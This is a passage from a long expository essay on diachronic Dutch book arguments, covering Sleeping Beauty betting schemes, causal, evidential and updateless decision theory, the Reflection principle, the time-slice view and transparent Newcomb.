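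A commenter objected that prisoners have separate interests, whereas Beauty is playing against herself. Schwarz replied that only the payoffs matter, and that accepting remains better even when both players want the same thing. But a causal thirder refuses the bet, even though she has no more control than the halfer. Whatever she does at another waking, her expected value for buying the bet now is ⅓ × $60 − ⅔ × $40, or about −$6.67. The halfer's loss therefore depends on both her limited control and the credence that Hitchcock's argument challenges.

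*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers by rejecting the other assumption. It argues that CDT is unsuitable for this problem, so a halfer should follow EDT, and that Hitchcock's bets then don't guarantee her a loss.

### Learning that it is Monday

Halfers disagree about what credence Beauty should have in heads if, after waking, she learns that it is Monday. David Lewis, who devised the bets against agents who don't conditionalize, argued in 2001 that it should rise to two thirds. On waking, she gives one half to heads, one quarter to tails and Monday, and one quarter to tails and Tuesday. Learning that it is Monday rules out Tuesday, which leaves heads twice as likely as tails.

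Draper and Pust found a simple Dutch book against this kind of halfer, with one bet on Sunday, when her credence in heads is one half, and another on Monday, when she knows the day and her credence is two thirds. In an example with figures from a recent forum post, the Sunday bet loses $14 on heads and wins $16 on tails, and the Monday bet wins $11 on heads and loses $19 on tails. Each bet has an expected value of $1 for her when the bookmaker offers it, but together they lose her $3 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Following EDT doesn't prevent the loss, because she knows that she will face the Monday bet only once.

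Double halfers, who keep a credence of one half after learning that it is Monday, refuse the Monday bet. But the same post describes another book for double halfers who follow CDT, which needs no bet on Sunday. At each waking, before Beauty knows the day, the bookmaker offers her a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $8 on tails. On Monday, they both then learn the day, and he offers her a second bet.

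| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, before learning the day | +$10 | −$8 |
| Monday, after learning the day | −$11 | +$15 |
| Tuesday, before learning the day | no bet | −$8 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 |

She accepts the waking bet because she values it at $1, and the Monday bet because she values it at $2. A double halfer who follows EDT expects the waking bet to cost her $16 after tails, so she refuses it.

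A commenter on that post suggested that Beauty should weigh outcomes by "reality fluid", an amount of existence that divides when she wakes more than once and recombines afterwards. In the commenter's view, Beauty should decline Lewis's Monday bet if it is for money, because the later Beauty with the bank account will bear the result, but accept it if it is for the quality of a meal she will soon forget. The post's author replied that every bet in the book could be made with meals, leaving her with worse food overall however the coin landed. The author also argued that accepting would mean caring twice as much about a forgotten Monday meal after heads as about the same meal after tails, which is a strange preference to need in order to defend a credence.

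A double halfer also needs a way to set her credences in other experiments. One general method is the Halfer Rule, under which she rules out the worlds that her evidence excludes and scales up her credences in the others in proportion. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, tests it with two fair coins. Beauty wakes on both days, sees one coin on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and doesn't know which day it is. If she sees heads, three worlds remain: heads on both coins, heads on the first only, and heads on the second only. The rule gives each a credence of one third, so her credence that the coins match falls from one half to one third. It falls by the same amount if she sees tails.

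She therefore knows on Sunday that her credence will fall whatever she sees, and if she follows CDT, a bookmaker can profit from it. On Sunday she bets $16 at even odds that the coins match. At each of her two wakings she takes a bet that loses $10 if they match and wins $6 if they don't. Either way she loses $4 in total. Conitzer considers a repair in which Beauty treats her present waking as randomly chosen from her wakings in the actual world. This restores her credence to one half here. But in a case by John Pittard, it gives different credences to two people who share all their information, and a bookmaker could profit by betting with both of them.

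### A book against EDT with either credence

EDT halfers avoid Hitchcock's book because their wakings are indistinguishable. In Conitzer's book against EDT, Beauty can tell some of her wakings apart, but the same reasoning still applies to them. She wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and again forgets Monday. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

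On Sunday the bookmaker sells her a bet for $20 that pays $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her a bet for $24 that pays $33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. He makes no offer in a grey room. The four possible sequences of rooms are equally likely.

| | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
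| Bet in the white room | −$24 | +$9 | +$9 | no bet |
| Bet in the black room | no bet | +$9 | +$9 | −$24 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. This rules out "black, grey" and leaves three sequences, each with exactly one white-room waking, so halfers and thirders agree that each sequence has probability one third. If she follows CDT, she values the bet at two thirds of $9 minus one third of $24, which is −$2, and refuses it.

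If she follows EDT, she notices that a black room would present her with the same problem with the colours exchanged, so accepting in the white room is strong evidence that she accepts in the black room too. There is a two-thirds probability of a black-room waking, in which case she expects to win $18 in total, and a one-third probability that there isn't one, in which case she loses $24. By her calculation, accepting has an expected gain of $4, so she accepts, and she does the same in a black room.

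Her calculation includes the black-room bets that win but leaves out the one that loses, because that bet loses only in "black, grey", which she ruled out when she saw a white room. In a black room she makes the same mistake about "white, grey". She would accept the bets even if the bookmaker told her his whole plan on Sunday.

An EDT agent could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other. Conitzer finds this implausible. If you see Kim being kind to someone on her left, you expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless you know of a difference between the two sides. A brain scan might show that Beauty makes decisions in white and black rooms with separate parts of her brain, but it might also show that the colour makes no difference. With these stakes, she accepts even if she is unsure that her two choices match, as long as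 she thinks the chance is more than two in three.

The sure loss doesn't require amnesia. Conitzer replaces Beauty's two selves with two people who reason alike and share a bank account. One wakes only if there is a white room and the other only if there is a black room, possibly on the same day. If they follow EDT, they jointly lose $2 in every case. Conitzer grants that a joint loss is less clearly a sign of irrationality than a loss by one person, since rational players in a prisoner's dilemma can both do badly. But those players have different goals, while these two people both want the largest possible balance in their shared account.

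### Counting the evidence twice

Paul Christiano's calculator bet shows the same fault in an agent who forgets nothing. She has a credence of one half in a mathematical claim X, and a calculator that is right 99 percent of the time tells her that X is true. Someone offers her a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At a credence of 0.99, she expects to lose $9.01 on average by taking the bet.

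Now suppose that the universe is large enough to contain N copies of her in the same situation, each with a calculator that makes its own random errors. She cares about the total amount they all win. If X is true, 0.99N copies see "true", and if they all bet as she does, they win $0.99N. If X is false, 0.01N copies see "true", and they lose $10N. An EDT agent who has already raised her credence in X to 0.99 values the bet at

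0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N ≈ +0.88N dollars,

so she accepts. By her prior, the same policy is worth

0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 10N ≈ −4.5N dollars.

The updating agent uses the calculator's reading once to raise her credence in X and again to count how many copies bet with her. She would risk up to $9,801 to win $1, as if her credence were about 0.9999. By her prior, she should risk no more than $99.

A bookmaker can turn this into a sure loss for the copies as a group. Before they use their calculators, he has each of them bet $5 against X at even odds. If X is true, they lose $5N on those bets and win back only $0.99N. If X is false, they win $5N and then lose $10N. Some individual copies still come out ahead, including any who see "false" when X is false.

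Commenters disputed whether she had counted the evidence twice. One argued in her defence that the number of copies who bet along with her is a consequence of her decision. Only those who see "true" take the bet, and they are more likely to be right than copies chosen at random. But the calculation using the prior also includes only those copies, and it still gives −$4.5N. The defence shows why she should count the copies, but not why she should also raise her credence first.

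Others thought her mistake was to ignore the copies who saw "false". Suppose those copies can bet against X on the same terms and will do so if she bets on X. Then, whether X is true or false, 99 percent of the copies win $1 and 1 percent lose $1,000. Together they lose $9.01N, so she refuses the bet whether or not she has updated. This solves the problem only if every copy is offered a bet, because if only those who see "true" are, the others have nothing to win or lose.

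A participant in the discussion extended the problem to evidence from proofs. The agent gives each of two unrelated mathematical claims a credence of one half, and many copies of her each try to prove one of the claims, succeeding whenever it is true. Let X now be the claim that both are true. When the agent proves her claim, her credence in X rises from one quarter to one half. She also reasons that if X is true, the copies who tried the other claim have proved it and will bet with her, doubling the winnings. She will therefore risk $2 to win $1 on X, although this is a losing policy when judged beforehand. Another participant pointed out that this is Conitzer's case of two people with different probabilities.

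Christiano concludes that an EDT agent who cares about all her copies should use her prior, without updating it first, to calculate the value of each act, including its effects through every copy in the same position. The adjustment people call updating is already part of this calculation.

### Judging the bets from Sunday

An updateless agent doesn't need a credence about which day it is when she wakes, because she chooses a single act for all wakings at which she sees the same thing. Since the payoffs from these bets add up, she can use her prior to value each bet separately.

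| Case | Bet she can accept | Bet she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock's bets | Sunday bet, $0 | waking bets, −$5 |
| Bets against Lewis's kind of halfer | Sunday bet, +$1 | Monday bet, −$4 |
| Bets against double halfers | Monday bet after learning the day, +$2 | waking bets, −$3 |
| Conitzer's rooms | Sunday bet, +$1 | bets in white and black rooms, −$3 |
| Calculator bet | none | bet after seeing "true", −$4.5N |

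A causal thirder also refuses every bet in the last column, although she updates on waking. (In the calculator case, she counts only her own bet, which she values at −$9.01.) This reflects a general result in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2017). In every game where each waking adds separately to the total payoff, a CDT thirder maximizes the payoff she expected beforehand, while a CDT halfer sometimes doesn't. Conitzer doesn't think this settles what Beauty should believe, because in other games an agent may act strangely for reasons unrelated to her beliefs, so strange acts are poor evidence against a credence.

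The absentminded driver problem is a case where payoffs don't simply add up. The driver gets nothing for leaving at the first exit, $4 for leaving at the second and $1 for driving past both. Suppose she can now randomize, driving on at each exit with probability p. Before she sets out, this policy has an expected value of 4p(1 − p) + p², which reaches its maximum of about $1.33 when p is 2/3.

Under generalized thirding, she has no reason to abandon that policy when she reaches an exit. She weighs each exit by how often she expects to reach it. She always reaches the first and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so her credences are 3/5 and 2/5. If she turns off now, she expects 2/5 of $4, or $1.60. If she drives on from the first exit, she expects $2, because she will turn off at the second exit a third of the time. If she drives on from the second, she gets $1. Driving on is therefore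 worth 3/5 of $2 plus 2/5 of $1, which is also $1.60. A halfer would give the first exit a credence of 2/3, value driving on at $1.67 and turning off at $1.33, and abandon the policy.

Battigalli (1997) credits Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein with pointing out that forgetting can set an agent against her own best plan. They also proved that the driver's result is general. As *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) states their theorem, a CDT agent with generalized thirding credences could follow any policy that is best beforehand, provided that nothing in the world depends on a forecast of her policy.

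The converse is false. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that the policies such an agent could follow are those that pass the standard first-order test for a maximum, and a policy can pass this test without being the best. She can get stuck with a worse policy, like the agent who took $10 on both sides of a coin when she could have had $20. Theodore Korzukhin's 2020 Dutch book against causal thirders also relies on a game in which the agent may settle on either accepting or refusing, and it works only if she settles on accepting.

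Oesterheld and Conitzer find a similar result for EDT in a 2024 draft: EDT is consistent with the best policy when the agent reasons like a double halfer. They have to assume that the agent's choice after one observation is no evidence about her choice after another, an assumption that Conitzer's coloured rooms example calls into question.

These results assume that a policy should be judged by its value before the start. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) defends this standard for AI systems and teams, arguing that such agents should judge their acts by the effect on the overall result. The standard also has a technical advantage. An agent who judges from where she stands needs credences about her location even at a decision point that her own policy makes impossible to reach. An agent who judges beforehand can ignore such points, because what she would do there doesn't affect the policy's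 value.

### When nobody made a plan

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) says the arguments of Hitchcock and Briggs lack a premise. Both arguments add up the bets Beauty makes at different wakings as if one person had made them all, although the drug erases her memory between them. He identifies the missing premise as consistency over time: an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her later self forgets the commitment or has different preferences. On Sunday, Beauty can commit both of her later selves, but on Monday she can't commit her Tuesday self.

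The argument also needs an assumption about how much each waking self cares about the others. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings across wakings, a policy of paying £x per coupon has an expected value of ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x pounds, so on Sunday she will commit to paying up to 67p. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, she will pay no more than 50p. She then bets like a halfer, and Hitchcock's bets don't guarantee her a loss by her own standards. If the coin lands tails, she counts the two $10 waking losses as an average loss of $10, which is less than the $15 she wins on the Sunday bet.

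Armstrong avoids assigning a probability to heads at a waking. His theory instead uses the coin's ordinary probability and the fact that identical agents decide alike. He describes it as a version of updateless decision theory for problems about an agent's own existence. If all of an agent's money goes into one account, she cares about the total, and the theory gives her the thirder's odds.

Armstrong's premise doesn't apply if nobody existed on Sunday. In the incubator version of the problem, a machine tosses a coin and creates one person on heads, or two people in separate but identical rooms on tails, so no earlier self could have made a plan or a commitment. He therefore adds a principle that two problems call for the same decisions if they have identical agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, however they came about. In support, he imagines that Beauty has also forgotten everything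 before Monday. It seems foolish for her to pay to get those memories back before she bets. But someone who thinks that a plan binds her because she made it will reject this principle, because under it, whether anyone made a plan doesn't matter.

For selfish people, Armstrong needs a further principle, and even then the price they will pay for the coupon depends on what selfishness means. Someone who cares only about this particular body will pay 67p, but someone who would also identify with whichever person the machine created on heads will pay only 50p.

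In the incubator case, a bookmaker has nobody to sell Hitchcock's Sunday bet to. He could still use the bets against double halfers by telling the person in the first room where she is before he offers the second bet. On heads, she is the only person there, and she loses $1. On tails, she wins $7 and the person in the second room loses $8. Together they lose $1, but unless they share their money, only the second is worse off.

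## Whether a loss spread over time shows irrationality

The two people in the incubator's rooms lose a dollar between them, yet it is hard to say that either made a mistake. Diachronic Dutch book arguments assume that one person who makes the bets on two days, by contrast, is irrational if she is sure to lose. One reason to doubt this assumption is that a Dutch book of the same form supports a principle that most philosophers reject.

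### Trusting one's later opinions

Bas van Fraassen put forward the principle in 1984 and called it Reflection. It requires that

P(A | my later credence in A will be r) = r,

where P stands for the agent's present credences. An agent who obeys it treats her later self as an expert. If she knew that by evening she would be 90 percent confident of rain, she would be 90 percent confident now. This is reasonable for someone who expects to learn more about the weather during the day and to reason well about it.

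Mahtani describes a woman called Delia who violates Reflection. At the start of an evening, Delia's credence that kebabs are healthy is 0.7. She thinks there is one chance in five that by 10 p.m. she will be drunk and irrationally confident of it, with a credence of 0.9. A drunken conviction tells her nothing about kebabs, so her present credence that they are healthy, given that she will end up at 0.9, is still 0.7. With dollars in place of pounds, a bookmaker makes two trades with her at the start of the evening:

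- he sells her, for $0.04, a bet that pays $0.20 if her credence at 10 p.m. is 0.9;
- he buys from her, for $0.70, a $1 bet that kebabs are healthy, on the understanding that she returns his money if her credence at 10 p.m. is not 0.9.

If her credence at 10 p.m. is 0.9, he then sells her a $1 bet that kebabs are healthy for $0.90.

| | Credence 0.9, kebabs healthy | Credence 0.9, kebabs unhealthy | Any other credence |
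|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on her own credence | +$0.16 | +$0.16 | −$0.04 |
| Bet she sells for $0.70 | −$0.30 | +$0.70 | refunded |
| Bet she buys for $0.90 | +$0.10 | −$0.90 | no bet |
| Total | −$0.04 | −$0.04 | −$0.04 |

Delia's loss is (0.9 − 0.7) × 0.2, or 4 cents, by the same formula as the art dealer's. Mahtani uses the same figures for Fred, a science student who will overreact if an experiment comes out the way he hopes. The result should raise his credence in his hypothesis to 0.7, but he will raise it to 0.9. He loses 4 cents on the same three bets, with the experimental result in place of Delia's later credence. But Fred is disposed to update badly, whereas Delia only suspects that she might, and she loses 4 cents even if she stays sober and reasons perfectly that evening.

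Delia could avoid the loss only by treating her own drunken confidence as good evidence about kebabs. This advice looks worse in Christensen's example of an imaginary drug called LSQ, which gives people a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it this afternoon, Reflection requires you to be 99 percent confident this morning that you can fly.

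In a case from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and expect to forget this meal eventually. You will then remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten, so your credence that you ate it tonight will be 0.1. According to Reflection, your credence should be 0.1 now, while you are eating it. A bookmaker could sell you a bet that pays $1 if you ate spaghetti tonight for $1, since you are certain you did, and buy it back for 10 cents once you have forgotten. You would lose 90 cents, although both times you believed what your evidence supported.

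Briggs collects several more cases. In one, from Arntzenius, monks toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the voyage with memories of mountains. You are on the mountain path, so you will keep your real memories. But when you arrive, your credence that you came through the mountains will fall to one half, because you would remember mountains either way. This future drop is no reason to doubt now that you are in the mountains.

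Briggs thinks Reflection also gives the right advice in a case from Luc Bovens. A scientist at a small-town university believes she has made a great discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt such discoveries within three months, with good reason. If she expects her later doubts to rest on true evidence that isn't misleading, she should be less confident now.

### One person or two

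Christensen concluded that diachronic Dutch books do not show that a person is irrational. He compared a person whose views differ between two times to two people who disagree. Suppose Ann's credence in rain is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.6. A bookmaker can buy a $1 bet on rain from Ben for 60 cents and sell one to Ann for 80 cents, which earns him 20 cents whatever the weather. Ann and Ben together are certain to lose money, but nobody would say that one of them must be irrational or that they have a duty to agree.

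People often have good reason to disagree with their earlier selves. In another of Mahtani's examples, someone's credence that the cricket will be cancelled rises from one half to three quarters when she sees storm clouds. A bookmaker who knew in advance how her credence would change could make 25 cents from her. We don't count this as a Dutch book because he couldn't have known. Fred's case is different because the bookmaker can foresee the mismatch from Fred's own disposition. But he can also foresee the mismatch between Ann and Ben, so foreseeability doesn't explain why Fred is at fault and they aren't.

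Briggs answers that a person's earlier and later selves should agree more closely than two different people do, because otherwise she could not reason or plan. She may change her mind, but she shouldn't adopt a policy of changing it in ways that make no sense to her now. Briggs thinks conditionalization is strict enough to prevent this while still letting a person learn. This is a good reason to want a rule for changing one's credences, but it comes from the needs of planning and doesn't depend on the bets.

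Another response is that Reflection describes an idealized person, whom Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock call Rational Joe. He sometimes misjudges his evidence, but he is as likely to underestimate it as to overestimate it, so he expects his later credences to be right on average. Briggs replies that most of us know of faults in ourselves that we can't correct, so we would be unwise to copy Joe, just as people who are not angels would be unwise to copy the angels' policy of never apologizing.

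### Telling good Dutch books from bad ones

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, tries to keep the Dutch book for conditionalization without the one for Reflection. She first restricts Reflection to agents who are certain that they will conditionalize, and that what they learn will be true. Under some idealizing assumptions, it then follows from the probability axioms. Other agents should correct for the error they expect:

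P(A | my later credence in A will be r) = r − D,

where D is the amount by which the agent expects r to be too high. In a case from Maher, you are 90 percent sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so persuasive that if he reports heads you will be certain of it. He will be right if he knows, and half the time if he is guessing, so your present credence in heads, given that he will convince you, should be 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. Here D is 0.05. For Delia it is 0.2, which takes her back from 0.9 to 0.7.

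Briggs then distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because the two beliefs can't both be true. Someone who believes that she believes both A and not-A doubts herself, perhaps with good reason. Her position is odd, but her belief could be true, since people do hold contradictory beliefs.

Briggs's suppositional test applies this distinction to bets. The test is to work out what the bets the agent actually accepts would pay in other possible worlds, including worlds where her beliefs are different and she would have accepted other bets. She is incoherent only if they lose in all of them. Suppose Delia stays sober, so she makes only the two early bets. In a world where she is drunk and confident by 10 p.m. and kebabs are unhealthy, those two bets would win her 16 + 70 = 86 cents, so by Briggs's test she is only self-doubting. Briggs follows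 Lewis in assuming that Fred can't be mistaken about the experimental result, so the test for him covers only worlds where the result is the one he learned. He loses 4 cents in all of them, which makes him incoherent.

In a draft called *Diachronic Dutch Books*, Mahtani objects that this assumption causes trouble for Delia too. Suppose that at 10 p.m. she will know her own credence, perhaps because someone offers her a bet and she notices how she responds. Her credence is then part of her evidence, so the test covers only worlds where she has that credence. If she stays sober, this excludes the world in which she wins 86 cents. She loses 4 cents in every remaining world, so she counts as incoherent under the test. But it is implausible that learning her own credence about kebabs made her reasonable self-doubt incoherent.

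Briggs accepted this result in correspondence with Mahtani, saying that a coherent agent has to know that she will conditionalize, and that doing so by luck isn't enough. Mahtani thinks this asks too much. She imagines a chess spectator who has heard from a master that one player can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator quickly and correctly works out which player it is, but isn't quite certain she is right. By Briggs's standard, the spectator is incoherent. In the published version, *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012), Mahtani concludes that we should reject all such arguments, including the one for conditionalization.

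Three years later, Mahtani proposed a test that leaves more room for conditionalization. A set of statements is logically inconsistent if they can't all be true whatever their non-logical words mean. By analogy, an agent is incoherent only if she would accept bets that lose money under every interpretation of the claims she is betting on. Alan, who paid $1.10 for bets on whether all whales are mammals, loses 10 cents even if "whales" means fish. Delia's loss depends on what "credence" means. If the word referred to half the quantity it does now, her actual credence of 0.9 at 10 p.m. would not count as "a credence of 0.9". She would lose 4 cents on the first bet, get the second refunded, and win 10 cents on the third if kebabs were healthy. Fred's bets don't mention credences, and he loses under every interpretation.

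Even so, Mahtani leaves open whether Fred's loss shows that he is incoherent. The diner who forgets that she ate spaghetti also violates conditionalization as people usually state it, because nothing she has learned since counts against her having eaten it. A weaker rule would apply only when an agent has gained evidence without losing any. Which rule the Dutch book supports depends on whether the bookmaker may know in advance what she will believe if she forgets. Mahtani says that what we let him know reflects our view of what matters to coherence. If so, we must decide whether forgetting is a fault before we can tell whether the bets are evidence that it is.

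In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla rejects Mahtani's test because people bet on claims with particular meanings, and a bet on something else is a different bet. He argues instead that Delia's loss isn't certain, because the bookmaker has to know at 10 p.m. whether her credence is 0.9. If her credence is 0.9 but he thinks it isn't, he won't offer the third bet, and she will finish 86 cents ahead if kebabs are unhealthy.

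Someone might reply that Delia knows her own credence and the bookmaker is entitled to know whatever she does. Rescorla denies that people always know their own credences. A defence lawyer may really think his client is guilty while convincing himself that he has doubts. Some philosophers have offered Dutch books against people who don't know their own credences. Mahtani's example is Charlotte, whose credence that London is a capital city is 0.75, although she is only 80 percent sure that her credence is 0.75. A bookmaker can pay her 80 cents for a bet that pays $1 if her credence is 0.75, and she loses 20 cents. Rescorla answers that her credence could have been different, just as a coin that has landed tails could have landed heads, so her loss wasn't guaranteed either.

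Rescorla may be right that Delia faces no sure loss, but this doesn't explain why she is blameless. A bookmaker who read her correctly 999 times in 1,000 would take 4 cents from her nearly every evening, and it is hard to see why she would become irrational if he never made a mistake. Rescorla claims only that the argument for conditionalization doesn't extend to Reflection, not that the argument succeeds.

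### Transparent Newcomb and the time-slice view

Brian Hedden gave Christensen's comparison a general basis in 2015. On his time-slice view, what is rational for a person now depends only on her present state of mind, not on what she used to believe or intend. The diner who has forgotten her spaghetti is not at fault, because she believes what her remaining evidence supports. The art dealer may still be wrong to move to 0.6, but only because her evidence at that point supports 0.8, not because 0.6 differs from her opinion the day before. Lewis's complaint that the dealer has two prices for one transaction also still partly applies, because her plan for tomorrow is part of her state of mind today.

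DiGiovanni uses the time-slice view to argue against updateless theories. He treats the agent before an observation and the agent after it as two decision-makers who share most of their values but have different evidence. The later one needs to consider the earlier one only as she would consider anyone else she might have to coordinate with. Any sure loss they jointly suffer results from two choices, and neither of them controlled both.

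His test case is transparent Newcomb, Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which you can see into both boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. A reliable predictor put $1 million in the second box only if it predicted that you would take only that box on seeing both full. You know all this, and you can see that both boxes are full.

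Once you see the boxes, taking both gets you an extra $1,000, but the policies compare differently beforehand. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, and you will take the $1,000 if you find the second box empty.

| Policy on seeing both boxes full | Forecast right | Forecast wrong | Value beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

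Neither policy dominates the other, and neither loses money. Still, an updateless agent doesn't take the $1,000, and an updateful agent would pay up to $979,010 to commit herself in advance if she could.

Suppose you think about the problem the day before and decide to take only the second box. DiGiovanni accepts that your earlier self should bind your later self if she really can, by psychological means or otherwise. Your later self then has no decision left to make, and you don't need an updateless theory to explain why binding her was a good idea. But an intention alone doesn't oblige your later self to act on it, just as your support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

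DiGiovanni argues that this does not rule out ordinary decisions, even though there is always a gap between deciding and acting. DiGiovanni's reason is that you usually learn nothing relevant in the gap, or else the intention itself causes the action and leaves nothing further to decide. In transparent Newcomb, however, you learn what is in the boxes and then have a choice to make.

DiGiovanni thinks that when people get their later selves to go to the gym or keep a friend's secret, the later self has her own reasons to do so. Once she has made the effort to set out, she would rather exercise than go home, and her conscience makes her unwilling to tell the secret. But he can't imagine making himself feel worse about taking both boxes when he can see the money, especially if the boxes contained whatever he cared about most.

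A defender of updateless choice could say that the later self is choosing a policy, and that the policy of leaving the $1,000 is more profitable. DiGiovanni again objects that it is more profitable only when judged by the prior, and that judging by the prior assumes what the defender has to prove. The defender can reply that DiGiovanni also assumes what he has to prove, as in the dispute over counterfactual mugging. DiGiovanni answers that he sees no independent reason to measure an agent's success from any standpoint but her own.

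He grants that your earlier self might benefit from convincing herself that updateless choice is rational. But this reason doesn't apply to cases like the incubator, where nobody existed beforehand to benefit. He also worries that people overestimate what their intentions achieve. Someone who could still have decided otherwise may give up the $1,000 without having had the benefit of a real commitment.

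The time-slice view alone doesn't require you to take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. A reader of DiGiovanni's essay suggested that a follower of FDT could accept the view and still take only the opaque box, because she doesn't know what is in it and thinks the forecast depends on her decision. She would disagree with an updateless agent only after seeing a full box or a coin that landed tails.

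### Whether the selves are one agent

It may seem odd to treat your earlier and later selves as strangers, since they live a single life and both want the $1 million. DiGiovanni agrees that they share this aim, but says it gives the later self no reason to leave the $1,000, because doing so adds nothing to a box that is already full. Briggs's point about planning applies more directly. If each self ignores what the others have decided, plans that take several steps become difficult to carry out, which leaves every self worse off.

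Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that it is partly up to an agent whether she is unified and decides on all her opportunities together, or disunified and decides on them one at a time. Provided that she can do the arithmetic and prefers more money to less, a bookmaker can exploit her only if she is disunified. Alan's credences are incoherent, but if he considered both of his bets together, he would notice the sure loss and refuse. A unified agent facing bets on different days would choose a whole strategy, with a move for every situation that might arise, much as an updateless agent does.

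Rabinowicz therefore thinks a Dutch book supports only the advice to conditionalize if you are going to make your decisions separately. This advice matters more for bets on different days than for simultaneous ones, because people find it harder to decide everything in advance and keep to it. Levi, by contrast, thought that only arguments from simultaneous bets had a good claim to be valid.

Rabinowicz's account is compatible with the time-slice view, but it shows that the person the bookmaker can exploit is the one who decides afresh at every moment. Her earlier self has a practical reason to want her later selves to conditionalize, even if they have no obligation to her earlier self. Whether she should become more unified is a separate question, and the answer may depend on how much she can control her future choices.

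Resolute choice is one way for an agent to act as a unified whole over time without her earlier self binding her later ones. According to Rabinowicz, McClennen denied that an earlier self could oblige later ones merely by adopting a plan, but thought that they should comply when the plan is a reasonable compromise from which they all profit. This gives your later self some reason to leave the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb, since without that policy she would probably have found an empty box. It gives less reason to pay after losing a bet, because the later self who pays gets nothing in return. DiGiovanni could also reply that once the box is full, your later self has already profited, whether she complies or not.

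Joe Carlsmith, whom DiGiovanni quotes, raises a different problem with Parfit's hitchhiker. In the desert, you would willingly set up a bomb to blow off your arm if you failed to pay the driver in town, and you would then pay to save your arm. Carlsmith wonders why you shouldn't skip the "expensive faff with the bomb" and simply pay. The binding-fee argument makes the same comparison, using lawyers instead of a bomb.

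DiGiovanni answers with a story in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you and the driver in town. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that your mother burn $5. Your mother has no reason to do it, because you are already safe. On the time-slice view, your later self is in the same position. But in the hitchhiker case, the driver rescued you because she predicted that your later self would pay. The story matches that case only if the driver rescued you because she predicted that your mother would burn the $5. With that detail added, it is less obvious that your mother should refuse, and people who disagree about the hitchhiker will probably disagree about her too.

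If no requirements of rationality link different times, it is puzzling that some sequences of choices look so foolish. Ryan Doody suggests that people want to be able to tell a flattering and believable story about themselves, and that a sequence looks irrational when someone passes up a chance to hide something unflattering. If Rhoda pays to swap her prize and then pays to swap it back, everyone can see that she wasted her money. Had she kept the second prize, she could have said that she wanted it all along. This might explain why such sequences look irrational, but it doesn't show that they aren't, since someone who thinks Rhoda really was irrational can accept that she also looks bad.

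### How much avoiding dominated policies leaves open

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that even if a rational agent must avoid sure losses over time, this requirement leaves a very wide range of beliefs and choices open to her. They are AI safety researchers responding to a habit in their field of choosing between theories of rationality by asking which one "wins".

Dutch books and similar arguments show that an agent is disposed to follow a dominated policy unless she behaves as if she had some prior and some utility function. They don't show which prior, or that she has to calculate with one. Someone who is 99 percent confident of rain and someone who is 99 percent confident of a dry day can both avoid being Dutch booked. In counterfactual mugging, neither paying nor refusing is a dominated policy, so an agent who avoids dominated policies can do either when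 Omega asks for $100.

Clifton and DiGiovanni consider other meanings of "winning" and find them no more helpful. Some methods provably do well in the long run, but only for an agent who can see how her attempts turn out and try again after any mistake. A method that has worked in the past is worth trusting only if there is reason to think that whatever made it work still applies, and basing that reason on past success would be circular. If what matters is the consequences of following a theory, judging it by whether its advice feels right doesn't help either. They conclude that an agent also needs principles, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses, that she accepts for other reasons.

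One critic said nobody thinks that avoiding dominated policies settles every decision, and asked whom Clifton and DiGiovanni were arguing with. They replied with examples of people appealing to success as if it settled which theory to accept. Others questioned Clifton and DiGiovanni's claim that an agent can avoid sure losses without a single prior. Their agent has a range of priors. She may adopt any plan unless some other plan is better on every prior in the range, and she uses a further rule to choose among the plans that remain. One participant asked whether she would still avoid sure losses if she worked out her plan again at each step.

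An agent with a range of priors will not, in general, avoid a sure loss over time. Suppose her priors for rain on Friday range from 0.4 to 0.8. On Monday she may pay 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, since this looks good at 0.8. On Tuesday, having learned nothing, she may sell the bet for 50 cents, since this looks good at 0.4. She has then lost 20 cents whether or not it rains. The reply in the discussion was that she must also rule out any plan that was dominated from an earlier standpoint. This rule never forces her to do something that looks worse on all her priors, since on Tuesday she may also keep the bet. But a supporter of the time-slice view has no reason to add the rule, because on that view what she paid on Monday is irrelevant to what she should do on Tuesday.

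Another participant argued that such an agent has a single prior after all. If she always bets as though the probability of rain were 0.6, then 0.6 should at least be within the range of what she believes. The reply was that 0.6 may be only a convenient way to describe her behaviour. Measuring credences by betting prices, as Dutch book arguments do, makes it hard to tell a credence from a convenient description of behaviour.

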